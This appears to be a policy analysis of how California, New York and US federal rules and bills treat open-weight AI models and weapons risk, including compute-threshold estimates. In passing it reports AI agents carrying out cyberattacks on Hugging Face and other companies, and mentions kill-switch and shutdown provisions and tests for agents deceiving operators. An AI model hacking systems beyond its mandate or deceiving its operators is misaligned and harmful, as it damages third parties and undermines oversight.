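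The New York act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that sells access from its own servers could try to avoid the law by refusing New York customers. An open-weight developer does not have that option because it cannot stop people in New York from running copies of its model.

New York's RAISE Act requires only large frontier developers to file a registration statement, so a hospital running a downloaded model should not be fined for lacking one. The registration clause sounds broader because it lets the office fine "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a statement on file, and the act never defines "large frontier model." But the fine applies only where the act requires a statement.

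### Enforcement and preparation in 2026

California's most prominent case against an AI developer in SB 53's first year concerned unreleased models. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29 over the July cyberattack that its AI agents carried out on Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open weights. The office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

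California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. The last two allegations resemble violations that SB 53 penalises, if the policies were part of a published framework or the statements concerned catastrophic risk. SB 53 provides only for fines, but California can still ask a court for an injunction under older laws, as it did here. A future attorney general might try the same approach against a company about to publish dangerous weights, though winning before any harm had occurred would be much harder.

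California's Department of Technology must complete its first review of the Act's definitions by January 1, 2027. It must consult the open-source community, among others, which is the Act's only reference to open source. The department's recommendations will not bind the legislature, but they could affect open developers considerably. They must keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier of AI development, which suggests raising the compute threshold as the leading companies train larger models. Open-weight models that trail the frontier would then be among the first that the law stopped covering. To address the legislature's warning about models behind the frontier, the department could instead recommend adding a capability test alongside the compute threshold, although outsiders would find such a test harder to check.

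New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Registration opened on November 10, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by January 1. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

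Spangler reports that Hochul has suggested the state could go further and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The final RAISE Act does not mention one, and a power to add reporting and publication duties probably does not cover it, so the legislature would have to pass a new law. Legislators would then face the same problem as the drafters of California's SB 1047, whose shutdown duty could not sensibly extend to copies outside the developer's control.

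## How have US presidents' orders and agency rules treated open weights?

No federal order or rule since 2023 has barred a company from publishing a model's weights. President Biden's administration required developers of the largest models to report the results of tests for weapons-related risks, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. President Trump ended that requirement when he returned to office. In 2026 his administration set up voluntary testing before release, reportedly with an exemption for American open-weight models. The tests measure hacking ability, so a model's usefulness for biological weapons did not affect whether it was exempt.

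| Step | Weapons criterion | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Part of the definition of the models developers had to report | Same reporting duties as closed models; a study of the risks |
| NTIA report, July 2024 | CBRN among the risks to monitor | No restrictions for the time being |
| Export rule, January 2025 (withdrawn May 2025) | A reason for the rule, but not a test | Published weights outside the rule |
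| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Government testing for CBRN risk; screening of DNA orders | Federal encouragement |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | None; the test is cyber capability | Not mentioned |
| Testing framework, August 2026 (unpublished) | None reported | Exempt at first, according to press reports |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None reported | No separate treatment reported |

### Order 14110 and the NTIA study

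Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry, to demand information from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The definition of those models included the weapons criterion, but until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed criteria, the reporting duty applied only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of compute, or above a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

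Under the order, a company training a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and planning to publish the weights had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the weights and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of any tests it had run of whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use. It could publish the weights whatever the results, because the order gave officials no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order.

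The order also gave the department 270 days to study models with "widely available" weights and advise the president on them. NTIA published the resulting report on July 30, 2024. It asked for public comments, received more than 300, and drew on existing research, but ran no experiments. For each kind of harm, it tried to estimate marginal risk by comparing open-weight models with closed models of similar ability and with older technology such as search engines. The main threats to public safety it considered were CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

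NTIA considered whether to restrict publication, promote openness, or monitor the risks and prepare to act. It chose monitoring because it judged that the evidence in 2024 did not justify restrictions but could not permanently rule them out. The government would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities, compare it with thresholds and act if a model crossed one, possibly by restricting access to weights. NTIA also suggested tracking how long open-weight models took to match the best closed ones. If a closed model could guide novices through growing a virus, officials could then use the usual lag to estimate how long they had before an open model could do the same.

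The plan depends heavily on that lag, because restrictions imposed after publication can't recall the copies. It also depends on information from inside the companies, much of which would have come from reports required by Order 14110. The order's revocation, six months after NTIA made its recommendation, removed that source.

### The January 2025 export rule

In its final week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Commerce Department rule that mainly concerned exports of advanced chips but was also the first US export rule to control model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to most of the world, with an exception for firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

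The rule did not cover published weights, because US export law generally exempts published information. The department also said that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. An American developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Brazil, but not to post them online, where the same bank could download them. This difference mattered less in practice because the companies with the strongest models did not want to release them, and the best-known large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had used less than two-fifths of the threshold compute.

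Open releases would also have loosened the controls on closed models. The rule did not apply to a closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, even if its developer had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train it. The EU's Code of Practice later took a similar approach to protecting weights from theft.

The department cited weapons development among its reasons for controlling advanced models, but the licence requirement depended on a model's training compute and whether its weights were published. Companies did not have to test whether a model could help develop weapons to determine if they needed a licence.

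On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. It complained of burdens on American companies and damage to relations with countries the rule had put in a lower tier. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the administration had promised a replacement without specifying its form or timing.

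### The change of policy in 2025

Three days after revoking Order 14110, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order directed officials to end the previous administration's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. His administration published its own programme, an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025.

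The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer but says the government should create a supportive environment for open models. One commercial reason it gives is that some businesses can't send sensitive data to an outside vendor. It also argues strategically that open models could become global standards, and that the United States should want those standards to be American. Its proposals include easier access to computing for start-ups and academics.

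A separate part of the plan, on biosecurity, would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including CBRN weapons. The plan's support for open models doesn't depend on the results.

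DNA screening suits open weights better than most safeguards because it works even if the developer has no control over the model. Someone who gets instructions from a private copy still needs biological material, and a supplier can refuse to sell it. But screening doesn't address chemical weapons, and the requirement covers only institutions with federal research funding, so a private buyer could look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

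### Why did the White House turn to testing in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the White House's change of course to that announcement.

As a first step, the Commerce Department announced agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the tests would still focus on biosecurity and chemical weapons, along with cybersecurity, and that CAISI would oversee the group of agencies running them. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result. It's therefore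 unclear whether a company has to submit a model it intends to publish.

The executive order that followed was narrower. Trump postponed an earlier version in May, and the version he signed on June 2, Order 14409, shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The order describes a voluntary process. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model" under the classified cyber benchmark. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together, to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers get the same tools.

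An open-weight developer could follow all these steps. It could keep the weights on its own servers while the government tested the model, let hospitals and banks use the model to find flaws in their software, and publish the weights later.

The text in the Federal Register does not mention open weights or biological weapons. But it says that nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models, and "publication" plainly includes posting weights.

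The administration's stated reasons were speed and defence. The order's preamble rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the goal as getting the best and safest technology into use quickly to defeat threats.

Testing for hacking ability had been part of CAISI's job. deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser on AI policy, warns in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* that the separate process could confuse companies about which agency to work with and on what. The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly. It also noted that the order continued a shift from the broader safety concerns of Order 14110 towards security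 against threats such as cyberattacks.

### The August framework and its exemption

On August 4, officials showed the finished framework to staff from the leading AI companies. They did not publish it, so its contents are known only through journalists' unnamed sources.

Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the White House framework exempted open-weight models from American companies such as the chip maker Nvidia. The framework asked only makers of closed American models to submit them for review, and only if the models had state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Ramkumar's sources expected this to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX.

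Axios' *Scoop* (2026) defined a covered model slightly differently, as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two terms. It also stated that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

On Ramkumar's account, biological capability has no role in the framework. Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a model that is poor at hacking but can guide a graduate student through making a dangerous virus. The framework doesn't cover the model, because its weights are open and it falls short on the cyber benchmark. A closed version would still be excluded because of the benchmark. Under Axios's wording, officials might be able to treat help with biological weapons as a national security risk and ask for the closed version. The open version would remain exempt,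 since the definition covers only "closed-source" models.

In the accounts by Ramkumar, Axios, and Dahlkamp and colleagues, no official publicly explains the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. This is a weak justification, because the exemption makes a difference only when an open model is strong enough to cross the capability threshold.

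Competition is a likelier reason. Ramkumar describes the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation, which fits the Action Plan's support for open models. Nvidia may also have had some influence. Its staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and its chief executive Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. The timing doesn't prove that he requested or secured the exemption.

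The exemption also lets a developer avoid testing by publishing the weights of a model that might qualify for it if kept closed. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do this because they earn much of their money from selling access to their models. A company that makes its money from chips or advertising would lose less revenue by doing so.

It may have changed soon afterward. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on August 5 that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to bring powerful ones into the framework. Even then, the tests were for cybersecurity.

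### What did critics object to?

Most objected to the secrecy. Mitchell quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. According to Mitchell, the defence was that the document concerned national security and was still changing. That could justify withholding the test questions, but a definition of "open model" seems less likely to help an attacker.

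Open-weight developers need that definition more than most. The EU guidelines explain at length which licences qualify for the Act's exemption. But an American company can't tell from press reports whether a licence that limits commercial use would disqualify it from the federal exemption, or how the exemption would apply if it published a small version of a model and kept the large one closed.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy and that critics warned the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. On the day of the meeting, Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that Senate Democrats also complained that the administration's AI policy was unclear. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of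 WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that many organisations use open and closed models side by side. These customers might eventually learn something about the closed models from government testing, though they don't know what the tests involve or what counts as passing. They would learn nothing from it about the open models, which are exempt.

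The Center for American Progress objected more broadly that the framework is voluntary only in name. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for clearance to release it widely. Ramkumar's industry sources also thought skipping the review was risky, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards.

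If the critics are right about this pressure, the exemption matters much more to open developers than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it spares them a delay and the risk of official disapproval. Federal power over a released model also depends heavily on the model being closed. If people had downloaded copies of Mythos, the June order could not have reached those copies.

The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary government power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It would also apply those protections to restrictions on open-weight models.

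### The September accord and the position since

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord sets out four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

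The accord followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking "in unintended ways".

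Neither report mentions weapons or separate terms for open models, although most of the signatories have published weights. The auditing commitment would do little about weapons anyway, because an auditor could find that an open-weight model works as its designers intended, answering hard biology questions accurately, while someone with a private copy uses those answers to prepare an attack.

Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it. In mid-October Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question, so it is uncertain whether the White House went ahead with its reported plan to include powerful open-weight models. The May agreements with CAISI remain the clearest federal route to testing models for biological and chemical weapons risks before release, but they too are voluntary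 and largely undisclosed.

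## What would the bills in Congress change for open-weight developers?

None of the main bills in Congress exempts a developer because its model is open-source. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would give a company that publishes its weights much the same reporting duties as SB 53 does. It would also add federal minimum standards, let the Secretary of Commerce halt a release over weapons risk, and override much of the California and New York laws. None of these proposals has become law, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

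| Proposal | Weapons criterion | Does publishing weights count as deployment? | Special rule for open models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks decide the terms of a licence | Yes | Low-risk models could get a licence for open release | Led to a bill in December 2024, which lapsed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Testing for "weaponization" | Yes, expressly | None | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
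| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Help with a CBRN or cyber weapon, as part of "catastrophic risk" | Yes | None | Referred to House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | One factor when officials update the definitions | Probably not by itself | None, but non-commercial use is exempt | Introduced in the House |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | Biological and nuclear threats, according to Cruz | Not reported | Not reported | No published text; stalled by September 29 |
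| Cantwell framework, October 2026 | CBRN threats, to be covered by federal standards | Not specified | Separate standards | No legislative text |

### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring developers to get a federal licence before releasing certain models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Their plan tied open release to weapons risk more directly than anything Congress has considered since. Reviewers would have looked only at safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and the licence would have set how widely the company could share the model. A low-risk model might have qualified for open-source release, while a riskier one might have been limited to vetted customers.

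Under the senators' plan, a company whose model could coach novices through growing a virus might have been allowed to sell access to the model but not to publish its weights. SB 1047 could have produced the same result, but it would have left the first judgement to the company rather than an official. The official would have needed a reliable way to measure weapons capability before release. The senators introduced a related bill in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

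The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, relies on testing instead. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit advanced systems for tests of "weaponization and loss-of-control risks" before deploying them (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). The bill defines deployment to include releasing open-source systems and uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Legisletter, *S. 2938*).

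MacKenzie describes a duty to take part in the tests, and the department would use the results to advise Congress on future rules. For open-weight models, the tests would give the government evidence while the developer could still withhold the weights. They would also restore some of the information that NTIA's monitoring plan lost when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable analysis from a research institute that worries about extinction from AI, found only a few small problems with the bill.

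### What counts as help with a weapon under the FRONTIER Act?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues on July 23, borrows heavily from SB 53. It keeps the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk. But it replaces SB 53's "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon by "assistance that is not publicly available", and it adds cyber weapons to the list.

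This avoids having to decide what an expert would know, but it creates a problem for open weights. If one company has already published a model that can guide novices through growing a virus, a second company about to release a model with the same ability could argue that its model's assistance poses no catastrophic risk. Anyone can download the first model, so that assistance is arguably already publicly available.

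A separate clause excludes public information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, as in SB 53. The Commerce Department could argue that the same limit should apply to "assistance". The company would reply that Congress included the limit in only one of the clauses. If the company won, the first open release of a model with a dangerous ability would exempt every later model from the rules on that ability. A completely literal reading would exempt even the first model once its weights were public, though a court would be unlikely to accept that.

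### What would an open release require?

Publishing weights counts as deployment, as it does in California. The bill also covers a company that sells access to a model and later publishes the weights. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, in which case the company must publish a new report by the time of release. This is sensible because the first assessment may have relied on filters that the published version won't have.

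The federal bill's upper tiers depend on AI spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over that period would qualify, although its revenue would be far below the threshold in California's SB 53. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue but only $700 million in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under SB 53 but not under the federal bill.

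Large developers would have to write and publish a framework, as in California. The framework would also have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and an independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed it. This partly addresses ARI's complaint that SB 53 lets companies promise as little as they like. The requirements could, for instance, make developers fine-tune a model during testing before they publish it, although the bill doesn't specify this.

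The bill would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to have a licensed outside organisation judge their precautions. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Publishing the weights can increase both, since more people can use the model and nobody can filter their requests. The bill doesn't explain how to weigh a benefit such as a cheaper hospital assistant against a small chance of a catastrophe such as an epidemic.

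The smallest frontier developers would still not have to test for weapons risk. But they could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules, whereas SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers.

The incident rules are also stricter than SB 53's, because developers would have to report unauthorised changes to a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt. If a developer whose licence forbids weapons work learns that a user has retrained its model on nerve-agent chemistry, it would probably have 72 hours to report this. As in California, a licence that allows any modification would apparently remove the duty to report.

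### Could the government stop a release?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development or deployment if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". No other pending bill comes as close to making an open release depend on weapons risk. An order could apply to particular "channels of access", so the secretary could bar a company from publishing the weights while letting it sell access through a filtered API.

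The process has two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. It takes effect when the company receives it and normally lasts up to 45 days.
- A final order needs written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on new findings.

The company could get a hearing within the department, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. It could generally go to court only after the final order, and suing would not automatically suspend the order. This matters a great deal for open weights, because if a company could publish them during the lawsuit, the outcome would be almost irrelevant.

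Imminence may be the hardest part to prove. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and a company could argue that an attack someone might attempt in three years is neither. The secretary could answer that the *risk* begins on the day the weights go online, regardless of when an attack might occur.

An order issued after the weights are published would achieve much less. It would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models distilled from it, unless the secretary decided otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A student who had simply downloaded the weights would not be bound. A website that kept offering the weights after learning of the order might be bound, if a court decided that it was acting together with the developer.

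The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, mainly targets models that run on company servers. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. A company would have to be able to shut such a system down if it offers access through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. This requirement probably wouldn't apply to a developer that only posts weights for download, but it could apply to a cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same model.

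CBRN capabilities appear in the Kill Switch Act only as a factor for the Department of Homeland Security to consider when it updates the definitions each year. Another factor is how developers make their weights available, so the department might try to add open-weight developers later. Those developers could not shut down copies on other people's computers, however. The bill's exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use would rarely help them, since open-source licences allow commercial use.

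*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes a power to shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because it lets the department issue an order only after an incident, such as a loss of control or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people. By then, copies of an open model would have spread. Lieu seems to have had closed models in mind. In August, he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

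### What would federal override do to SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. For three years, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" such laws, according to the text quoted in the Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper explains that "development" meant anything a developer did before deployment, and warns that the draft could override state laws on frontier developers.

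For open-weight models, that would have removed state rules that apply before release, when they can do the most good. California could have kept its incident reports, which come after release, but probably not its requirement to plan for and assess weapons risk beforehand. The draft offered little on open models beyond a government report on "model weight, data center, and open source security".

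*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, by Policy Gradients, says the draft's override of state laws drew so much criticism that the sponsors had to respond to it in the new bill. The FRONTIER Act's override has no time limit but covers only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of state laws the bill would override.

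| State rule | Likely result under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework and summaries of risk assessments | Overridden; similar federal duties replace it |
| Reporting incidents to the state | Overridden; state attorneys general can opt in to receive the federal reports |
| New York's registration and its power to add reporting duties | Overridden |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Probably survive |
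| General laws, such as those on unfair competition | Survive |

The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it would block existing state laws. It would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 aren't new. The sponsors' summary suggests that the bill would block existing laws too. Jay Obernolte's office also promises a "uniform national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which would make little sense if California's SB 53 stayed in force.

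A large open-weight developer would probably face stricter rules overall, because the federal bill includes most of what the states require and adds minimum standards, audits and emergency orders. But New York could no longer demand weapons assessments some weeks before publication. The federal ban on misleading statements is also narrower than California's, because it covers only knowingly false statements in the report published at release.

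The bill would leave the largest gap in disclosure rules for smaller models. Its federal duties begin at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the under secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it. But its override of state disclosure rules applies to any "AI model". If a small firm fine-tuned an open model on virology until it could guide a student through making a dangerous virus, federal law would not require the firm to disclose the risk, and states could not. California's legislators had said they might need to regulate such firms later.

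A state law that banned dangerous releases, as SB 1047 would have, doesn't fit clearly into any of the three subjects on which federal law would override state law. A developer could argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole. It would be strange for Congress to override the states' disclosure laws but leave states free to pass much stricter ones.

### The Senate talks and Cantwell's framework

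In September 2026, Senate leaders were discussing a bill closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on negotiations between majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Cruz wrote that he was working on risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

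The senators had not published a text. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, adds that the Secretary of Commerce could ask companies to prove they were taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, and the proposal's effect on open-weight developers depends almost entirely on that. Neither account mentions open-source models.

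The measure would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Without a text, it's impossible to tell whether it would have blocked enforcement of all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and January. Even a finished bill might not have become law, since Rozen reports that Trump considered existing powers adequate. The FRONTIER Act was also still in committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House.

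Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of Thune's negotiations and published her own plan on October 7. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, write enforceable standards for catastrophic risks, including CBRN threats. Developers could release a covered model only after an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards.

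Cantwell also wants "specialized standards" for open-source models, to reduce catastrophic misuse while giving their developers clear guidance. These would be separate rules rather than an exemption. Her plan doesn't specify whether they would be stricter or looser than the rules for closed models, or whether an open-weight model with a restrictive licence would count as open-source.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell's plan has no legislative text and could become more than one bill. A committee aide told the newspaper that testing a model's ability to design biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be able to check whether AI agents deceive their operators. The aide left the penalties to later negotiation.

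The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded two days later. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state law, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Cantwell's six principles do not include overriding state law. Open-weight developers have a stronger case than most for a single standard, since they can't keep their models out of states whose rules they dislike. But if that standard covers only the largest models, it would also prevent states from requiring weapons-risk disclosures for smaller ones.

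## Are small and distilled open models with biological capability covered?

These models usually aren't covered. In one recent comparison, all 13 open-weight models outscored specialist biologists on a written test about dangerous pathogens. At least one of those models, and probably several, took less training compute than the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The EU can designate such a model individually, but California and New York have no equivalent power, and New York has repealed its only clause on distilled models.

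### How much compute do these models take?

The usual estimate of training compute is about six operations per weight for each training token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, compute the model's prediction, and the other four compute how to correct the weights.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, the estimate uses only the *active* weights, the ones that process a given token. One example is Beam, an open-weight model released in November by the American company Reflection. It has 501.3 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Using the total would make the estimate about 21 times too high and put Beam well above the EU's threshold.

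Training a model with 30 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is 27% of the EU threshold and 2.7% of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in California and New York. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about 0.5% of the EU threshold.

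Beam's main training run used 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines also allow a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Reflection used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. About 77 percent of that time was productive, and the chips averaged 18 percent of their rated speed, so this method gives 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, within 10 percent of the first estimate.

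But Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. This run used about 10,500 chips, and its compute depends on how close they came to their rated speed. At 12 percent of that speed, Beam's total compute would be just over the EU threshold, while at 6 percent it would be only 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Either is plausible, since Reflection reports 8 to 14 percent for an intermediate stage of training. Even at full rated speed, the total would be below 10<sup>26</sup>.

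The table adds some other well-known open-weight models, using their developers' published figures where possible. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B uses the company's figure of 2.1 million chip-hours and assumes the chips ran at half their rated speed. For Kimi K3, TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives 2.8 trillion total weights. The rest of that row is a rough guess that assumes K3 activates the same share of its weights as Kimi K2 and trained on about as many tokens as Beam.

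| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical distilled model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | No | No |
| Hypothetical mid-sized model | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
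| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 5 billion | Not published | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
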